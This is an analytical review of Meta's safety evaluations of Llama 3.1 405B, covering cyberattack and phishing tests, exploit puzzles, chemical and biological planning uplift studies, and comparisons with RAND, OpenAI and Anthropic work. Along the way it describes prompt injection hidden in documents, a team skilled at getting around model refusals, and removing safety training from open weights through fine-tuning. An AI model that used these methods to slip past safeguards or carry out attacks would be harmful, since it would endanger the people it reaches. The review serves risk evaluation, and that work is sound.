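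By contrast, experienced teams gained the most from AI in a three-day contest described in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026). The article reports Hack The Box's own figures for 120 teams that used AI systems that can act on their own and 958 teams that did not. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others to begin with. These figures therefore deserve much less weight than the RAND trial.

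The chatbots in RAND's trial were out of date by the time RAND published it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands. With the models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The human participants in RAND's trial had up to eight hours, and almost none solved the harder challenges.

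In Meta's study, a novice had to understand the model's advice, type in the commands and work out what had gone wrong. An agent does all of this itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. People can also connect Llama 3.1 405B to such tools, but the RAND result came from much newer models and does not show that Llama could do the same.

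## What could the model do in automated cyberattack tests?

In 2024, Meta connected Llama 3.1 405B to tools of this kind in one of the three automated attack tests that Wan and colleagues report. Across the three tests, the model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Neither did very well, but Meta put little effort into improving their performance.

### Deceiving a simulated victim

Spear phishing is fraud aimed at a particular person. The attacker uses what they know about the victim to trick them into opening a malicious file or revealing confidential information. Doing this well takes time, so a model that could automate it would let one attacker target far more people.

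Meta had a language model invent the victims, each with an occupation, interests, a location and a cultural background. The model under test then chatted with another model playing the victim and tried to win the victim's trust. Meta tested five models on 250 cases each, using versions of Llama without refusal training. Llama 3 70B scored the attempts.

Four people also rated ten conversations per model from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3.1 405B 2.62 and the open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. With only 40 ratings per model, the gap between the first two is too small to mean much, but Mixtral was clearly worse.

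Surprisingly, the judge model counted 14% of the 405B model's attempts as successful, but 24% of the smaller 70B model's, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. If each figure comes from 250 conversations, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Llama 3 70B was attacker, victim and judge in its own trials, so it may have scored higher because it responds well to its own style of argument. That can't be the full explanation, because the judge also rated GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B well above the 405B model.

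Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like real people. The judge's scores correlated closely with human ratings (0.89), but the judge and the human raters were all scoring conversations with the same simulated victims. The agreement suggests that the judge can recognise persuasive writing, but the test didn't measure how many real people would open the file.

Meta concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater phishing risk than models people could already use. The scores support this, although Meta can't cut off someone who runs Llama privately the way OpenAI could cut off a GPT-4 Turbo customer.

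### Attacking a computer alone

For the second test, Meta gave the model control of a Linux machine with standard hacking software and told it to attack a Windows server. A program ran each command the model wrote and returned the result as the next prompt, for 100 rounds. The prompt also contained five leaked usernames and passwords, one of which was valid on the target.

Meta used public reports on ransomware gangs, which typically encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, to list more than 35 steps. These ranged from scanning the network, through gaining access and hiding traces, to encrypting files and deleting backups. Meta rated each step as low, medium or high risk.

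There were 85 runs: 23 with the 405B model, 22 with GPT-4 Turbo, and 20 each with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. No model completed a high-risk step. All four completed at least one medium-risk step, and the 405B model and GPT-4 Turbo completed several different ones. The 405B model was good at finding out which services the target was running, but it failed to use this information to gain access, and all its attempts to exploit vulnerabilities failed.

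Twenty-three failures are less reassuring about an automated attacker than about a human one, because software can easily repeat an attack many times. If the model succeeded in 5% of runs, there would be a 31% chance of seeing no success in 23 runs, but someone who ran it 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. At 95% confidence, the success rate could be as high as about 12% per run.

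The set-up was also basic. Meta used a single agent, tried three similar prompts and kept the one that worked best. It didn't give the model reference material to search, train it further for the task, or ask it to plan or reason step by step before acting. Wan and colleagues write that skilled or patient attackers who used these methods might get better results, and they point out that the test covered only Windows. They still judge that attackers are unlikely to succeed with autonomous agents based on Llama 3, which is a stronger claim than their test can support.

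### Small exploitation puzzles

The third test came from an earlier version of Meta's benchmark. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes software that generates small programs with a deliberate flaw. Most of the programs are new each time, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The model reads the code and must supply an input that triggers the flaw. Grading is simple because it checks whether the input works, though some puzzles give partial credit.

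Llama 3.1 405B scored highest of the models tested. Wan and colleagues put its lead over GPT-4 Turbo at 23% in their summary and 22% in their results, but don't say whether they mean percentage points. They call this incremental progress, not a breakthrough, and stress that the tests used toy programs far smaller than real software.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that Llama 3 did not outperform traditional security tools on these challenges. But Wan and colleagues compare it only with other language models, and their point about traditional tools is a general observation about real software. That observation may well have been true in July 2024, but the challenge scores aren't evidence for it.

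### How much did the weak set-up matter?

A month before Meta released the model, Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's security research team Project Zero, had shown how much the puzzle scores depended on the set-up. They noted that Meta's original prompt asked only for an answer, so the model had no room to reason. The model also couldn't run the program to see what happened. A human researcher would find the puzzles very hard under those conditions.

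Their own system, Naptime, let a model write out its reasoning, browse the code, run calculations and watch the program run in a debugger. The model could also make several separate attempts, and the software automatically checked whether any had worked. The table shows scores out of 1 on the buffer overflow puzzles, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
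|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Meta had originally published a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, so Naptime raised it twentyfold. Some of the increase comes from extra attempts, but most comes from the tools and the room to reason. When Glazunov and Brand added a single sentence telling Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash model that it needed to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

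The twentyfold improvement was Naptime's best result. On a harder set of memory puzzles, after the researchers had removed an unintended easy solution, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts from 0.32 to 0.55. Given one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime's tools than without them. Glazunov and Brand thought models still had to improve substantially before they could make much difference to professional security research, where much of the work is deciding where to look.

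These results don't show how much Naptime would have helped the 405B model, so it would be wrong to multiply the model's score by 20. But a score shows only the least a model can do, and a low score from a weak set-up is poor evidence of its full ability.

The table also casts doubt on Meta's comparisons between models. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored more than nine times as high as Gemini 1.5 Pro, largely because its answers varied more and sometimes earned partial credit by luck. With proper tools, Gemini solved nearly everything and GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved. A weak set-up can therefore rank two models in badly the wrong order, which makes it hard to use one to show that a model is "no more dangerous than its peers".

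Wan and colleagues cite the Naptime result, including the factor of 20, and say they plan to explore such methods. A month was not long to rebuild the tests, though Meta chose the release date. The problem is probably less severe for the ransomware test, because the model could at least run commands and use the results.

### Can a language model grade the tests?

Meta relied mainly on language models to grade the phishing and ransomware tests because reading every transcript by hand would have taken a long time. Four human raters reviewed 50 of the 1,250 phishing conversations. Wan and colleagues describe this as a one-time check with a small number of people.

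Wan and colleagues also admit that a judge model in the ransomware test produced false positives, crediting models with steps they had not completed, but they don't say how often. These errors would make the models look too capable, so they can't explain why no model completed a high-risk step. They do make the reported successes on easier steps less certain. Overlooking real successes would weaken Meta's conclusion more, and Wan and colleagues give no rate for that error either. It is less likely for the dramatic steps, since a transcript in which a model encrypts the target's files would be hard to misread.

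The paper contradicts itself on how many models did the judging. According to the results section, the ransomware scores came from a consensus of three judge models, but the limitations section refers to "our current single LLM judge" and lists a consensus as future work.

### Risks to people who build on the model

Meta also tested whether attackers could turn an application built on Llama against its owner or its users. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives the model text meant to override the developer's instructions. The attacker may type it directly or hide it in a document that the model reads, such as a CV containing an order to recommend the candidate. About 22% of Meta's 251 handwritten injections worked on the 405B model, compared with the 26% to 41% that Bhatt and colleagues had found for earlier models. But each test used a single prompt, and a real attacker can keep rewording.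 Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for such attacks, caught 71% of the injections hidden in documents and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents.

Llama also wrote insecure code about as often as its competitors. When Meta asked it to complete existing code, an automated scanner found a known weakness in 31% of its answers, against 30% for GPT-4 Turbo. When Meta asked for new code from a description, the figures were 39% and 35%. Meta chose the prompts to provoke such mistakes, so rates in everyday use should be lower. However, Meta also checked answers by hand and found that the scanner missed about a fifth of the insecure ones. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), the first version of the benchmark, had reported an average of 30% across seven older models, so the newer models showed no obvious progress.

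Meta's two papers give different results for the remaining test, which concerns code interpreters. Code interpreters let a model run the code it writes, and a malicious user might ask the model to attack the computer it is running on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 405B model complied with 10.4% of malicious prompts and calls it "particularly susceptible", while Wan and colleagues report 1%.

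Neither paper explains the difference. Both used the benchmark's set of 500 prompts for interpreter abuse, and Wan and colleagues specify that their figure is for the model without filters. The two rates would mean about 52 harmful answers and 5, a gap far too big to be due to chance. Meta may have tested different versions of the model or used different judges, but neither paper mentions this.

The 1% could also be a mistake. Wan and colleagues write that Llama's rate is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's "only 0.8%", and their summary describes the Llama models as more susceptible than their peers. Those descriptions fit 10.4% much better than 1%, which is barely above 0.8%. But 1% also appears in their summary as the bottom of a range, so it is probably not a simple typing error. For a developer, the difference is between roughly one malicious request in ten getting through and one in a hundred.

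A judge model read the code and decided whether it complied with the request, but nobody ran the code, so neither figure shows that an attack would have worked. Meta advises developers to isolate the interpreter from the rest of the system in any case.

### What others could check, and what has changed since

Unlike the internal safety benchmarks, these tests are public. Meta's online documentation covers the phishing and autonomous attack tests as well as the older ones, and Meta also released the code for the practice network. The British government's Inspect Evals collection includes a version of Wan and colleagues' benchmark built on Meta's code. Glazunov and Brand could measure the puzzle test's weakness and find its unintended easy solution only because Meta had published the test. Outsiders could not repeat every result exactly, because Meta did not release the Llama versions without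 refusal training.

Meta's doubts about language models' ability to find vulnerabilities in real software soon looked outdated. In July 2024, Wan and colleagues wrote that the task required multi-step reasoning beyond current models. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that by November, Naptime's successor had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for its developers to fix it before release. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already available when Meta ran its tests.

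By 2026, autonomous attacks on practice targets were no longer unusual. The agents that solved RAND's challenges that April worked much like Meta's but used far better models. A few weeks earlier, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek had predicted, in an essay quoted by Willison, that people would soon find many serious vulnerabilities just by pointing an agent at a program's source code and asking for them. In July 2024, by contrast, the best model in Meta's tests struggled with programs about 100 lines long.

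## Did it help people plan a chemical or biological attack?

In Meta's other study with human participants, small teams, some with help from Llama 3 models, wrote plans for fictitious chemical or biological attacks. The study was better designed than the hacking study in several ways, but Meta published far less about it. Wan and colleagues reported counts, p-values and doubts about the hacking study in an appendix. Meta described the weapons study in five paragraphs of its technical paper and one of its safety post, and gave no scores.

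### How the study worked

Meta recruited participants for their scientific or operational experience and put them in teams of two. Members of low-skill teams had no formal training, while members of moderate-skill teams had some training and some practical experience in science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a plan covering four stages of an attack: obtaining a harmful agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it.

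Control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model, either the 405B or the smaller 70B, connected to web search, a tool for running code and several hundred scientific papers that Meta had collected. Meta made more effort to bring out its models' abilities here than in the hacking study, where participants used the model through a plain chat window.

Each team worked either with a model or without one, so improvement from practice couldn't be mistaken for help from the model, as it could in the hacking study. But the comparison is fair only if the two groups of teams were similar to begin with. Researchers usually assign teams at random for this reason, and Meta doesn't say whether it did.

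Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored every plan at each of the four stages. They judged, among other things, how accurate and detailed the science was, how well the plan avoided detection and how likely it was to succeed. Meta then combined these scores into one overall score for each plan.

Experts can disagree about questions like these, so Meta used a Delphi process, in which each expert scores the work alone, hears how the others scored it and why, and then scores it again. Meta doesn't describe its own version, but *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a similar RAND study published six months earlier, describes the one it used. Eight judges scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score explained why, then the judge who had given the highest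 did the same, and the others added anything those two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score.

This procedure makes a plan's score depend less on who read it. It doesn't correct for differences between the teams, which can be large. The scores could also be biased if the experts knew which teams had a model, and Meta doesn't say whether it kept this from them.

Meta found "no significant uplift" when it compared all the teams that had a model with the control teams, or when it looked separately at the 405B and 70B models and at chemical and biological plans. After reviewing the results with its experts, Meta concluded that there was a "low risk" that releasing the Llama 3 models would increase the danger of such attacks.

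Meta said in its safety post that the testing was meant to find out whether the model could help people "plan or carry out" attacks, but the only study it has described was about planning.

### What "no significant uplift" leaves open

Meta did not name the experts or publish the number of teams, their scores, the size of the difference between the groups, a confidence interval or a p-value. It mentioned a preliminary study that included "a robust power analysis" to make sure the sample was large enough, but did not publish that analysis.

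Statistical power depends on the size of the effect, as the hacking study showed, so a reader can't tell what "large enough" means without knowing what effect size Meta assumed.

Some invented numbers give an idea of the range. Suppose there are n teams in each group. The smallest difference that the study has an 80% chance of detecting is then roughly:

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from team to team. With 20 teams per group, the formula gives a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which means the average team with a model would have to write a better plan than about four in five control teams. With 50 teams per group, it gives 0.56, or a better plan than about seven in ten, but a study of that size would have meant recruiting 200 people for a sensitive six-hour exercise.

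The subgroup results are even weaker evidence. The next table shows the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that each comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting. These figures assume that half of the teams with a model had the 405B, and that half of all teams planned a biological attack.

| Teams per group | All teams | 405B teams against all control teams | Biological plans only |
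|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The 405B comparison is the most relevant to the decision to release that model. Meta presents the subgroup results as confirming the main result, but they add little to it, because a study that can't detect an effect in the whole sample will usually fail to detect it in half the sample.

If the models had improved plans by half a standard deviation, a study with 20 teams per group would have missed the effect about two times in three. Meta may have had many more teams than that, and the true effect may have been zero, but its published account is also consistent with a small study that missed a real effect.

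The scores would also have shown how good the plans were. Equal scores are reassuring if both groups wrote hopeless plans. But if the plans were competent, the model added nothing because people could already plan an attack using the web alone, which would be an alarming result that has little to do with Llama.

### Two studies that did publish their numbers

Two studies from January 2024 dealt with nearly the same question, and Meta could have followed their example. Neither found a statistically significant effect.

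| | Meta | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Teams of two, number unpublished | 12 main teams of three | 100 individuals |
| Time allowed | 6 hours | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | 5 hours |
| Models | Llama 3 70B and 405B, with tools | Two unnamed models from 2023 | GPT-4, without tools |
| Average change with a model | Unpublished | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | +0.88 (experts) and +0.25 (students) on a 10-point scale |

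Mouton and colleagues gave each of four scenarios to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two each had a different language model as well. Judges rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility, and a combined score measured its overall viability. Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, against 3.52 for plans written without one. The p-value was 0.64, so chance could easily account for the gap. No plan scored in the range the researchers labelled satisfactory.

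They stated that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting one as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Under the usual rule, halving the effect quadruples the sample needed, so the sample would have to be closer to twenty times as large. The 1.0 figure also overstates the test's sensitivity. Their published figures imply that 1.0 is about the smallest observed difference that would have counted as statistically significant, so a real effect of that size would have reached significance only about half the time. For the usual 80% chance of detection, the models would have had to raise scores by about 1.4 points, or 40% of the average score without a model.

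Differences between teams were much larger than any effect of the models. The researchers added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all fifteen. The third was skilled at getting around a model's refusals. It scored highest, although only four judges read its plan and they skipped the Delphi discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the logs, this team seems to have succeeded by reading academic papers carefully, with very little help from the model.

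Mouton and colleagues stated in their key findings that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, but wrote in their conclusions that their results "could not disprove the existence of risk". The scores published in their report support the second statement much better than the first.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with shorter tasks. It had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people at student level. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five questions, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. The graders did not know who had used the model.

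With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The experts had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. The experts may have gained more because they knew how to use the answers, or because their version answered more questions.

Neither gain was statistically significant, but that depended on the threshold OpenAI used. Researchers who make many comparisons are likely to find one that looks significant by luck, so OpenAI set a stricter threshold. It noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. Meta also made several comparisons but doesn't say whether it corrected for them. A correction would have further reduced its study's power to detect a real effect.

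OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and might help experts find information about biological threats. It also warned against relying on significance tests here. Such tests are meant to keep researchers from reporting effects that don't exist. In a safety test, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm, especially if the developer can't recall the model.

Meta and OpenAI both reported no statistically significant difference. OpenAI published the size of the difference and called the matter unresolved. Meta called the risk low without publishing the size, so readers can't tell whether the teams with Llama did slightly worse than the control teams, as in the RAND study, or noticeably better, as OpenAI's experts did.

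### Was it right to keep the details secret?

Some of the secrecy was clearly justified. The scenarios, the plans and the experts' comments on them could all help an attacker, and a detailed marking scheme nearly lists what a good plan needs. OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and its marking scheme for this reason. Scores for each stage of an attack might also be sensitive if they showed where a model helped most. Naming the experts could have exposed them to harassment or worse.

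It is much harder to see how an attacker could use the number of teams or the average difference between two groups. Publishing a large uplift might attract attackers to a model, but Meta said it had found none. By July 2024, OpenAI had published average scores, group sizes and the statistical tests it used, and Mouton and colleagues had published every team's score. Mouton and colleagues didn't name their judges, but they did give the judges' occupations.

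Later reports include similar figures without revealing any dangerous content. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) names the outside firm that tested Amazon's model for chemical and biological risks. The paper reports that the firm used 120 prompts, three experts scored each answer, and the direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy. It doesn't publish the prompts, but it does disclose the unflattering result that the model directly answered 44 prompts that experts had said it definitely should not.

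*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which a developer shows an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, any details that are too sensitive to publish, and then publishes a statement from that body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later applied this rule when it graded developers, so a company was not marked down for withholding a dangerous detail if an outsider vouched for it.

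The standard came out a year after Llama 3.1 and formally covers question sets, not studies with human participants, so it would be unfair to criticize Meta for not following it. But Meta had already worked with outside experts on the study, and it could have asked one of them to sign a statement that the sample was adequate and the conclusion followed from the scores.

### How much does a written plan say about real danger?

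Even if Meta's study had plenty of statistical power and the models really didn't improve the plans, its results might not carry over from written plans to real attacks. The exercise could overstate or understate how much the models would help a real attacker.

Meta's study could exaggerate the danger because it tested planning, and Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had assumed, and took the rarity of biological attacks as a sign that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise holds people back. A language model can also make a plan look better than it is. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, but wondered whether people without it had found the same details and not written them down. Meta's experts gave marks for detail, so the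 same effect could have distorted its results.

Researchers disagree about how large the gap is between having instructions and succeeding in the laboratory. Many assessments treat the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and find hard to put into words, as a barrier. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues against relying on this barrier, partly based on conversations with Llama 3.1 405B and two commercial models.

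In other respects, the exercise could understate the danger. Two people working for six hours put in 12 hours in total, while a team in the RAND study could put in 240 and a determined group could spend months. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days, according to *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. With more time, people can check for mistakes by the model and learn which questions get useful answers.

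A time limit can also exaggerate uplift. If the model mainly saves time, its users will be ahead after six hours, but the control teams will catch up if the exercise goes on for weeks. Meta's limit could therefore have either hidden uplift or exaggerated it, and there is no way to know which without running a longer exercise.

A more serious gap is that Meta's exercise ended with a written plan, so participants never needed help with an experiment that had gone wrong. Someone trying to make a weapon would have failures to diagnose and would keep going back to the model with questions. The exercise couldn't measure how much the answers would help.

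### What happened when people went into a laboratory

The best evidence on this last point came nineteen months after the release, from a trial of newer models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

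The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The developers' filters for dangerous biology questions were off. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that was just short of statistically significant. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish it.

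Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it does make a very large effect on novices look unlikely.

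The trial also shows that a carefully prepared power analysis can be wrong. Before it began, the researchers consulted experts, ran pilot tests and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core sequence. The work was far harder for novices than expected, and so few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Meta's assurance about its sample size also rested on a preliminary study. Readers can see that the trial's plan went wrong because Hong and colleagues published their assumptions and the outcome, but nobody outside Meta would know if its plan had gone wrong too.

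Written tests with similar models had very different results. In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce. Participants in the laboratory trial had similar trouble. The models gave them good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

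The two studies suggest that models help novices much more with written exercises than with lab work. If written exercises tend to exaggerate a model's real usefulness, Meta's finding of no uplift on one is more reassuring than it first appears. But this holds only if Meta's study could have detected an uplift, which is hard to judge without the missing numbers.

The laboratory trial gives Meta's conclusion some independent support. Llama 3.1 405B was a year older than the models in the trial and is unlikely to have helped the same novices more than those models did. The trial provides much less evidence about people with some training, like those in Meta's moderate-skill teams, and none about chemical weapons. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate,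 because better tools built around a model could make it more useful.

Some developers have become less willing to rule out the risk for their own newer models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against weapons-related misuse because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that Hong and colleagues gave the novices in their trial. Their result is compatible with Anthropic's caution, since the trial couldn't rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success.

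## Did Meta test the model that an attacker could make from the weights?

In OpenAI's early 2024 study of biological threats, the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Using such a version matters even more when a model has open weights, because anyone can train its refusals away, as research cited in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* shows. So a developer that wants to know what determined attackers could do has to test the model without refusals.

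### The charge against Meta

The Center for AI Policy published *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) three days after the release. The group wanted Congress to set minimum safety standards and license the most powerful models. It credited Meta for testing voluntarily but wrote that, as far as it could tell from the technical report, Meta had tested only the safety-tuned model. It called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system" and noted that researchers had destroyed Llama 2's safeguards for $200.

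The technical report was a poor basis for that conclusion because it mostly doesn't specify which version Meta tested. The cybersecurity paper by Wan and colleagues is more specific. The table covers the tests of what an attacker could do with the 405B model.

| Test | Meta's description of the model | Did it have refusal training? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a simulated victim | "helpful-only" | No |
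| Human hacking study | "unmoderated" | Unclear |
| Attacking a computer alone | "unmoderated" | Unclear |
| Small exploitation puzzles | "instruction tuned" | Probably |
| Chemical and biological study | None given | Unknown |

The charge is wrong about the phishing test. Wan and colleagues say they used helpful-only versions of Llama so that refusals caused by safety training would not be mistaken for a lack of ability, which is the concern the Center for AI Policy raised. They don't mention using similar versions of the competing models, so refusals may have lowered the competitors' scores but not Llama's. GPT-4 Turbo still scored higher than the 405B model.

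The charge is probably right for the exploitation puzzles, since "instruction tuned" is the usual name for a released chat version. Testing that version may not have changed the results much, because OpenAI later found that its own safety-tuned open-weight model never refused its hacking tests. The lack of tools in Meta's set-up probably limited the model's performance much more.

### What did "unmoderated" mean?

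The other two hacking tests are harder to classify because Wan and colleagues don't define "unmoderated". An unmoderated model could be one without refusal training, or the ordinary chat version without a filter such as Llama Guard 3.

The "unmoderated" model may have been one that could still refuse requests but ran without separate filters. Meta calls the model "helpful-only" in the phishing test, and the change of wording may be deliberate. Meta also presents the results of both "unmoderated" tests under the heading "without guardrail mitigations", and the guardrails described elsewhere in the paper are separate filters. The same heading covers tests of whether Llama writes insecure code, where there would be no reason to remove its refusals. However, Meta had a helpful-only model available and wanted to simulate attackers, so it would have made sense to use that model in the "unmoderated"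 tests.

Their terminology is too loose to settle the question. They write in their limitations section that their results measure "a base model with and without guardrails applied", but they can't mean a base model in the usual sense, because they gave the puzzles to instruction-tuned models.

The difference could affect how to read the results, because a model that refuses to help with the serious steps of an attack could produce much the same results as one that lacks the skill. In another test, Wan and colleagues asked Llama models directly for help with cyberattacks. The models complied more often with requests about scouting a network and tended to refuse more serious ones, such as gaining full control of a machine. Similarly, no novice in the human study gained full control, and the automated attacker was good at scouting but failed at the later stages.

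However, the descriptions of what went wrong suggest that the model lacked skill. The automated attacker tried to exploit vulnerabilities and failed. The participants' published comments are about how useful the advice was, and none mentions a refusal. One expert complained that the model tried to be too helpful. Refusals were therefore probably not the main reason for either result, whichever version Meta used.

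A count of refusals would have made this much clearer. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a later OpenAI study and asked for refusal rates before and after the company modified its model. It also asked which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability.

### The version matters most in the weapons study

Meta doesn't say which version of the model the teams used when planning chemical and biological attacks. The Center for AI Policy wrote that it saw no evidence that anyone had tested whether the model could help develop biological weapons after its safeguards were removed. That was accurate, but it doesn't mean Meta used the safety-tuned model. Meta had made a helpful-only version for the phishing test and could have given the same one to the planning teams.

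Refusals are likely to matter much more here than in the hacking tests. In Meta's own benchmark, the chat version gave harmful answers about weapons too rarely to measure. A team with that version might have spent six hours asking questions that the model refused to answer. The finding of "no significant uplift" would then reflect the model's refusals, which an attacker can remove, more than its knowledge. If the teams had a helpful-only model, the same finding would be better evidence about what the weights contain.

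A tester who examines only the safety-tuned version of an open-weight model can badly underestimate what an attacker could get from the weights. When OpenAI later tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on detailed questions about creating biological threats, the safety-tuned version scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above the experts' level of roughly 20%.

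Meta could have told readers in one sentence which version it used. This seems unlikely to have helped an attacker, and Meta had already disclosed which version it used for the phishing test.

### Adding abilities the model did not have

Testing a helpful-only model shows what the weights can already do, but not how much better an attacker could make the model at a particular task by training it on specialist material.

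Meta reports no such test. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might build more successful automated hackers by training the model further, and suggest that future evaluations could try this. In the weapons study, Meta gave its models web search and several hundred scientific papers, which can make up for some missing knowledge. But papers are less likely to improve a skill that takes practice, such as finding the mistake in a failed experiment.

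*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* cites Meta's technical paper as an example of developers estimating harm from how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, and criticises this approach for studying only the released version. That is too harsh a description of Meta's work, since its two human studies measured whether people performed better with the model's help, and its phishing test used a model that was never released. The criticism is fair about further training.

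### OpenAI's attempt at a fuller test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI modified the model as an attacker might, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a similar model from scratch.

The researchers first made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained specialised versions for biology and hacking. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and work through specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors. For hacking, they gave it a terminal with security tools and trained it on 264 competition challenges. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

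It compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology training greatly improved the model's results, partly because the model stopped refusing. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for this. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 on average.

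The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No version completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints from the researchers. Many failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. The researchers weren't surprised that more training on hacking did little to fix these, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks with tools.

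That explanation makes it risky to apply the hacking result to Llama. Meta doesn't describe comparable training for Llama 3.1 405B, so an attacker might have been able to improve it more. But the work would have been more expensive, because Llama is larger than gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI's study probably also achieved less than an attacker could. The researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but that a well-funded attacker searching public source code for flaws might be able to afford them.

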